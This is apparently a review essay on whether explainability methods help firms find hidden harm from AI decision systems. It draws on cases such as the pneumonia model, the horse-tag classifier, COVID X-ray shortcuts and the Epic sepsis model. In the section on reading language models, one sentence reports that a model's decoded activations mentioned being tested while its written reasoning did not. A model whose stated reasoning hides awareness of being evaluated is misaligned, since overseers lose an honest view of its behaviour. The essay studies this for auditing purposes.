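# Explainability and undetected harm from AI decision systems: does it find faults, and will firms pay for it?

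## Undetected harm, explainability and the other ways to find faults

Lenders, hospitals, employers and insurers now leave many decisions about people to statistical models. Developers train such a model on thousands of past cases, adjusting it until its predictions fit the known outcomes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text in a broadly similar way and produce advice as well as scores. All of these systems make mistakes, and firms and customers catch many of them. Undetected harm is damage from a system's outputs that neither the firm nor the people affected have traced to the system.

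One possible remedy is to understand the system better. Explainability is the degree to which people can work out why a model produces its outputs. An explainability investment is any money, staff time, computing or accuracy that a firm gives up to understand its model better. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that research on the subject is older than the current AI boom but became an organised field after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding it. They also fairly criticise the field for never settling what its main words mean.

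### Why harm goes unnoticed

People harmed by a decision system often see only the decision in their own case, not the pattern across cases. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, can't easily tell from that one refusal whether it was wrong.

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the true outcome, which researchers call the problem of selective labels (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). In the standard example, a judge detains a defendant instead of granting bail, so nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Similarly, a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates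 how accurate and fair the models are for everyone who applies.

Harm can also appear late. A missed tumour may take years to show, and by then few people will think of the software that read the scan. Some wrong outputs also look right. For example, a chatbot's bad advice on a drug dose is as fluent as its good advice.

These causes can combine. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims overall, but 8% among people whose clinics still write receipts by hand. If 10,000 people in that group make valid claims, the model refuses 800 of them, 400 more than it would at the overall rate. A refused claimant may suspect a mistake, but cannot tell whether their refusal is one of the 400 extra ones or one that would have happened anyway.

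The insurer is hardly better placed to notice the errors. Suppose the group also makes 1,000 invalid claims and the model refuses them all. The records then show 1,800 refusals out of 11,000 claims, about 16%. Another group of the same size, with roughly 9,580 valid claims and 1,420 invalid ones, would have the same refusal rate at the ordinary error rate, so comparing raw refusal rates would not reveal the first group's higher error rate. That requires knowing which refused claims were valid, but a claim is usually not investigated further once it is refused. Studying only the paid claims doesn't help, because they include no wrongful refusals. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls that approach naive and considers using a second model to predict the missing answers, but that model's errors can also distort the comparison.

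A simpler method is for assessors to re-examine 100 refused claims from each group. They would find about 44 wrongful refusals among the people with handwritten receipts and about 21 in the other group. This check takes little work and would give strong evidence of a fault, but it depends on someone having thought to sort customers by type of receipt.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to make a system explainable is to use an interpretable model, one that people can read for themselves, such as a short scorecard or decision tree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. US courts widely use COMPAS, a commercial tool that computes a defendant's risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence substitute. It predicts an arrest within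 two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising a sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much an added rule must reduce the error to be included in the model. At λ = 0.01, the reduction must be at least one percentage point. Anyone can then dispute the resulting model, including what it leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, that many judges may not know this, and that a transparent model would make the omission obvious.

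Rudin says that building a readable model takes computing, analysts' time and knowledge of the domain, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Computing seems to be the smallest of these demands. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tried sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary way of growing one. But they capped training time at 300 seconds, so on datasets of that size the extra time is a matter of minutes.

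People disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. In credit scoring, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models, gained three to five points of AUC. (AUC is the percent chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower; guessing scores 50.) But *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that a small readable model performed comparably to a black box on data from the lender Lending Club. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a limited loss of accuracy across 16 pharmaceutical tasks. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data with meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's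 electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while being able to read the results let the team correct the data, which improved predictions far more. The loss seems to be small and to vary from case to case, and a firm can measure it on its own data. These findings don't help with free text, because nobody has built a readable model that does what a chatbot does.

### Explaining a complex model after training

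A firm that keeps its complex model can add an explanation method, which gives a simplified account of the model after training. The most common kind is feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the inputs.

SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory. Each input's share of a prediction is the average of what it adds across every order in which the inputs can be introduced. For example, the insurer's model might give a claim a 10% chance of refusal with neither the amount nor the receipt type, 20% with the amount alone, 30% with the receipt type alone and 60% with both. The amount adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The receipt type adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30. The two shares sum to 50, the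 gap between 10% and 60%.

Real models have many inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each one, so 20 inputs give more than a million. Practical software avoids testing every combination by approximating or by using the structure of particular models. It also needs a rule for what "not knowing" an input means. It can replace the input with values from other claims, or only with values that are realistic given the rest of this claim. Sarpong and Commey point out that these choices give different answers unless the inputs are independent.

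LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates a model's behaviour around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that LIME is less stable than SHAP and needs more computation than SHAP's fast versions. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the output. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

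These methods are popular because the firm gives up no accuracy and the software is often free, but they take staff time. Rudin observes that when a prediction looks odd, analysts have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, adds that explanations can expose trade secrets or private data.

### Looking inside language models

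A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce a word. Internal inspection, also called white-box work, is the study of these computations. It is difficult because a single number usually helps represent many concepts at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites an activation x as a list z, typically much longer, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. One common version of the training minimises

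‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes bad rebuilding and the second punishes non-zero entries. Another language model then reads the texts that produce high values in a given entry and proposes a label, such as "Byzantine Empire". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the technique does worse than simpler methods when an investigator already knows which concept to look for, and that its strength lies in turning up concepts nobody had listed. That would suit undetected harm, which by definition nobody has named yet. But nothing in the training rewards entries that people can read, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, and a label can fit well while naming something that merely accompanies what the entry does.

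Training sparse autoencoders at scale takes a lot of computing and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing for its suite as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of a newer model family, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Most of the work is running the original model to collect activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one measurement on Mistral-7B in which this step took about 25 times as long as the training computations on those activations. A firm investigating one concern in one model would need only a fraction of such a suite.

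Activation oracles need far less computing. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Training took 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half the answers were too generic to check.

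*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few phrases of text, another rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards a close match. Anthropic says the tool is too expensive to run over every word of a long transcript, since it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each activation. Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a good match proves the text identifies the activation but not that it describes it correctly, just as a library shelfmark identifies a book but gives very little information about its plot.

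The cheapest option is to read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, which staff can do without special tools. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for smaller companies, warns that such justifications may sound plausible without reliably reflecting the internal process. Anthropic reports transcripts in which text decoded from the model's activations mentioned being tested but the written reasoning never did. Still, a firm that rents a closed model over the internet may have only the written reasoning to check, because it has no access to the activations.

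### Finding faults without an explanation

Firms can find faults in other ways than explainability, and most of them are cheap. One is output testing, also called black-box testing, which means feeding inputs to a model and examining what comes out. The insurer could submit the same claim twice, changing only the receipt from printed to handwritten, and see whether the decision changes. This requires no access to the model's workings and no record of which claims were valid, but the tester has to think of varying the receipt.

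Comparing outcomes across groups requires less guessing about what causes a fault, but it needs group labels and, as the insurer's 16% showed, correct answers for the refused cases. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain the model. This is sensible when the outcomes become known, as with a weather forecast, but much harder when the decision itself prevents anyone from observing them.

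Monitoring in use tracks a model after launch and raises an alarm when its inputs or outputs shift. A fault present at launch causes no shift, so it raises no alarm. Complaints cost the firm almost nothing to collect, and claimants know whether their own claims were honest, so an insurer that sorted its complaints by type of receipt might notice twice as many from one group. But people complain only if they suspect an error. To help, US lending law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, though some analysts cited by O'Shaughnessy argue that the notices rarely give people anything to act on.

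Explanations could do better than other checks at exposing a rule before anyone has guessed which group it hurts. Suppose the insurer's past fraud cases happened to involve handwritten receipts. A handwritten receipt is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. A readable scorecard would show it as a line that subtracts points, and a reader could question that line without knowing whether any claim was valid. Investment in explainability has to be judged by the faults it finds that cheaper checks would have missed.

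### From an explanation to less harm

An explanation by itself repairs nothing. Four things have to happen before it reduces harm.

An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no simplified account can be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. The errors can be serious. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history, because two models can make the same predictions from different inputs.

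Someone, usually an engineer at the firm, then has to read the explanation and recognise the fault. An engineer who sees "receipt type: 30 points" may take it for a sensible fraud signal. O'Shaughnessy also notes that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between two explanation methods when they disagree.

Finally, the firm has to act. O'Shaughnessy describes guidance in which the US Federal Reserve asks banks for "effective challenge" of their models. This requires independent critics with enough influence to get changes made. Without them, the developer produces the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about it.

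All four steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 70% of the time once the earlier ones have, all four succeed 24% of the time, and the insurer can expect to prevent about 96 of its 400 extra refusals. The 70% is invented, but the multiplication is a reason to be cautious about any study that tests only one step and reports success.

### The two questions

Four kinds of evidence address whether paying to understand a model helps a firm find harm it would otherwise miss. Case reports can show that this has happened, but not how often, because missed faults are rarely reported. Some experiments test whether people recognise a fault when an explanation displays it. Others use planted faults, which researchers deliberately build into a model. Because the researchers know which faults are present, they can measure a method's detection rate (the share of those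 faults it finds) and its uplift (how much better investigators do with it than without it). Developers' own reports concern real models, but the developers choose what to publish.

There are three ways to study whether firms would pay for this understanding without outside pressure. Economists can model when an investment's private return (the gain to the firm) is smaller than its social return (the gain to everyone, including the firm). Surveys and spending records give evidence of what firms do now, though firms may not do what they say in surveys. Studies of firms under pressure from regulators, courts or customers can show whether firms change their behaviour when their incentives change.

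## Case reports of faults found in prediction models

Supporters of explainability often cite cases in which someone examined how a model reached its outputs and found a fault that its accuracy score did not show. Three of the best documented cases concern pneumonia, photographs of horses and COVID-19. In two other cases, researchers checked outcomes and found serious faults in systems that US hospitals were already using.

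### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through layers of calculations that people can't easily follow. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset the network scored an AUC of 86, compared with 77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

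The project was also testing a less accurate system that learned readable rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one of its rules treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home might have denied asthma patients the care that was lowering their death rate.

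Accuracy scores couldn't reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. Comparing predicted with actual deaths among asthma patients wouldn't have revealed it either, since the low predictions were correct and would become wrong only if a hospital acted on them. This is a form of the selective labels problem, because the data had no record of what would have happened to the same patients without intensive care.

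The team shelved the neural network because they worried that it might contain patterns like the asthma one that nobody had noticed, perhaps one about pregnant women. They had not seen the asthma pattern itself in the network, but they were confident that it had learned what the rule system had learned, and they knew ways to repair that, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but an analyst could correct that by changing one weight. Its AUC was nine points lower than the neural network's on one dataset and about two points lower on another.

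About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph of how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Staff can look at any graph and delete or redraw it. The model scored 85.8, against 84.3 for logistic regression and 84.6 for a random forest, a black-box method that pools many decision trees. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, so on this data the accuracy cost had gone.

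The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain also seemed to be at lower risk, probably because they too got care earlier. The rule system of the 1990s had learned no rule about chest pain, so this pattern had gone unnoticed for about twenty years.

Output testing, a simpler check that needs no readable model, might have caught the asthma problem. The network had only 46 inputs, so an analyst could have taken some real patients' records, changed each input in turn and recorded how the prediction changed. Someone would still have had to notice that the asthma result was odd, and a list of such results is itself a crude explanation. The case is therefore good evidence for examining what a model has learned, but weaker evidence for giving up accuracy to do so.

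Models also get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same kind, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine every term. A fault that affected a small group of patients could easily have been in the rest.

### The source tag on the horse pictures

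PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained to recognise its 20 categories. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. On horses they were almost level, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.)

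The team then made heat maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the bottom left corner of some pictures, where there was a small copyright tag with the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

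The team tested this by editing the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

Nobody spotted the tags for almost a decade, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call clear evidence that analysing a model from observations "does not work". That goes too far, because the delay shows only that accuracy scores on this one collection didn't help, and people may not have tried much else. Testing the classifier on horse pictures from another source would probably have lowered its score straight away, though without revealing why.

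The same study also found a fault in the neural network. The evidence was in the heat maps, but the researchers, who were looking for faults, missed it when they went through the maps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it only with SpRAy, software they had written to sort heat maps into groups of similar ones. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups, two of which showed the tag. For aeroplanes, it produced an unexpected group in which the network was relying on the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so other images are padded by repeating their border pixels, and around an aeroplane the padding is usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

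Both classifiers were research models, so the faults put nobody at risk.

### The COVID-19 models that recognised the hospital

In 2020, many research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such models relied heavily on shortcuts. They had suspected this before they applied explanation methods to any model, because of how other groups had assembled their data, according to their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

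The positive and negative images typically came from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a dataset to imitate this practice. Its 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and other web sources, and its 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources separates positive from negative images perfectly, so a model can score well by recognising the source.

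Other groups had generally published instructions for building their models, not the trained models, so the team had to rebuild them. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team made and audited hundreds of versions. Output testing provided the first hard evidence of a fault. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the team counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. These results alone would have given a hospital good reason to reject the models.

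Heat maps then helped to identify the shortcuts. They often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. The team confirmed the effect of the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

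They also trained networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and back, to see what would change. The networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders. Training each network took about a week on a single graphics card, compared with about five hours for a diagnostic model. Most firms can afford that, though the skilled staff who design and interpret such tests probably cost more.

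The explanations also helped reveal shortcuts that outside testing can't expose because they work at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained at new hospitals could therefore also have come from shortcuts, and they concluded that only a minority of it reflected real signs of disease. Without a way to see what the models were using, they would have had little reason to doubt the half of the performance that remained.

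Checking the data can sometimes replace checking the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detector models, each built to pick up one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detector can tell positive from negative images in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method works before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but it finds only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

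DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) turns some of this advice into free software tools that check X-rays before training. It also cites a review, done a year into the pandemic, that found none of the published models clinically viable.

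Few patients, if any, were at risk from these models. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals fear liability. One model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that health systems across the United States used to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The programme automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

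The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

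The algorithm predicted health-care costs, which its designers used as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* notes that the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. A developer who compared predicted with actual costs, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

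Explaining individual scores would probably not have exposed the fault. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, so an explanation method would have shown past illnesses and treatments raising the score, which looks sensible. The mistake was choosing to predict cost, and the designers knew they were predicting cost. Anyone who knew this, and also knew that Black patients had less access to care, could have raised the concern before launch at no expense. This counts as understanding the model, but it requires documentation and a critical reader rather than an explanation method.

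The comparison that exposed the fault is simple arithmetic, and a hospital could have done it years earlier with its own records, but outsiders seldom have the data. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that most such algorithms are proprietary and that they had a rare opportunity to see the inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes. This access also let them work out the cause, which pointed to a remedy. They reported the bias to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% by one measure. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped manufacturers would run such basic audits before a product reaches patients.

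### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its predictions with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means the model misses two of every three patients with sepsis and about seven of every eight alerts are false.

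Part of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from IHPI, a University of Michigan health institute, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. As with the cost algorithm, the model looked better when tested against the target its developer chose than against what doctors cared about.

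A more readable model would not have solved this. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version was a regression with fixed weights, the same broad type of model that the pneumonia team had chosen because people could read it. A doctor with the full list of weights could have questioned any odd ones, but weights don't show how often a model is right. The second version, which Epic released in November 2022, uses many decision trees trained on each hospital's own data with a clinical definition of sepsis. It is harder to read but appears to predict better.

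Researchers also found the second version's problems by checking outcomes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 82 to 92, but staff received a great many alerts, and most were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) helps to explain how a model with a high AUC can give mostly false alerts. The model updates its prediction throughout a stay, and many evaluations count only the highest prediction. The second version's AUC was 86 by that method but 62 when every prediction counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

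Reading the second version of the model could still help, because its inputs include the medicines a patient has received. If antibiotics raise the score, some alerts may arrive after a doctor has already suspected an infection. Correct predictions of this kind would still raise the AUC, but someone reading the model might ask whether the alerts came too late to be useful.

### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

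Case reports cover only the faults that somebody found, so they don't show what share of faults a method catches. Suppose researchers have published 20 cases in which an explanation exposed a serious fault. Explanations caught 80% of such faults if the models in use contained 25 of them, but only 1% if the models contained 2,000, and nobody knows the total. Output testing and outcome comparisons have the same problem, so we can't tell which method is better by counting published cases.

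Researchers also have more reason to publish a success than a failure. A team that studies heat maps for a month and sees nothing odd has little to write about, and it can't tell whether the model was sound or the maps were useless. The failures in the pneumonia and horse studies were reported only because a better tool later found what the first one had missed, and without the better tool both studies would look like complete successes.

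All three successes also came from researchers who develop readable models or explanation methods themselves. They had the skill to use these tools well and an interest in showing that they work. These cases therefore don't show whether an ordinary engineer would notice the same faults, which experiments can test.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because public case reports may leave out many faults that explanations exposed. A firm that finds a fault in its own model can fix it quietly, and it has obvious reasons not to announce that the model was harming customers.

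## Experiments on whether explanations help people spot faulty models

In an experiment, unlike in a case report, researchers plant the fault themselves, so they know it exists. They can show the faulty model to people, with or without an explanation, and count how many notice the fault.

Whether explanations help people spot faulty models depends a lot on what those people are trying to do. An engineer wants to know whether the whole model is sound and can look at as many cases as time allows. A front-line worker, such as a claims handler or a doctor, has a single case and must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers want to see a model's inner workings for debugging, while clinicians care more about whether its output makes clinical sense. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen,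 Johnson and colleagues, 2022) also separates questions about a whole model from questions about a single prediction.

### The husky and wolf study

The best-known experiment comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

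They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanation of each prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

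That is a large effect, but the design probably exaggerates it. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, because both mistakes suggested it. No group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same ten pictures twice. The students also never saw a classifier without such a flaw, and perhaps some of them would have distrusted any model once they saw how it worked.

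A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem a firm faces. It used two classifiers that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from giveaways such as author names and message headers. The researchers removed many of these before training the other. The flawed classifier was more accurate on ordinary test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two side by side and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

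Other workers then improved the flawed classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant to religion. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in all, the classifier did much better on the outside pages. Few experiments test whether people can repair a fault. The researchers knew which classifier was better because they had collected 1,638 outside web pages. A firm could also have found this fault by testing outputs on such pages, but the workers managed without them.

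### Which faults heat maps reveal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers and tried 15 attribution methods on them. The methods did best at exposing a model that used the background as a shortcut. The researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and the model could then sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. The methods' heat maps highlighted the background.

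Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, but the map for a mislabelled picture was nearly the same as the one from a model trained on its correct label. They also imitated a coding error that resets part of a network to random values. Several methods still produced almost the same maps as before, including some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique used in the horse discovery. A firm using one of those variants could therefore see a plausible map even though its model was broken.

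The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and its heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of map, and 2 or 3 for the model with the background shortcut. Most people said the shortcut model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

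Participants were much firmer about the other bugs, but mainly because they could see without an explanation that the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could judge the dog breeds for themselves, but don't know whether the same would happen in a field where testers lack that knowledge.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

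In all of these experiments, the shortcut was in the pictures that people saw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They altered hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs so that the pictures in one category had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding this signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that category.

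The heat maps could highlight the tag or the stripes when a picture contained them, but on pictures without them, the maps gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong with the model. The maps were poor at revealing the blur even when it was present. They also tended to highlight the tag for sound models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model depends on it. Researchers in the horse and COVID-19 studies avoided this problem by editing the pictures and checking whether the output changed.

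The team also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Some people saw heat maps. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of a concept test, which measures how much the model depends on a feature that the user has defined in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

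| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked unless people were warned, and that even then only the concept test led them to reject a faulty model. The ratings allow a slightly more favorable reading. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept tests rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a firm with a launch date would probably still release the model.

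This result matters more for undetected harm than any other in this section, because the methods worked worst when the firm had no suspicion to test. They worked best when a cheaper check would have been enough. A firm that already suspects a shortcut hardly needs an explanation, and neither does a regulator who asks about one suspected feature. The insurer, for example, could simply compare printed and handwritten receipts. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar problem in medical imaging, where techniques for detecting shortcuts often cover only one kind and require someone to know about it beforehand.

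There are two reasons not to generalize too far from this. One is that the hardest test assumed an investigator who sees only pictures without the shortcut. In the horse study, about a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, and heat maps revealed it although nobody had suspected it. The chance of finding a shortcut depends on how common it is and how many explanations someone looks at. If 1% of the insurer's claims had handwritten receipts, a random sample of 50 explanations would include none of them about 60% of the time.

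The study also covered only images. In a table of claims data, every input already has a name, so "receipt type" could appear in a list of influential inputs even if nobody had suspected it, although someone would still have to find it odd.

A firm can check cheaply whether an explanation contains the information an investigator would need. Chen and colleagues trained an algorithm on the same explanations that people would see and had it answer the same questions, such as whether the model's training data contained a systematic error. When one type of explanation helped the algorithm far more than another, it also helped people more. However, the algorithm has to learn from examples of each fault, so this check too works only for faults that someone has already imagined.

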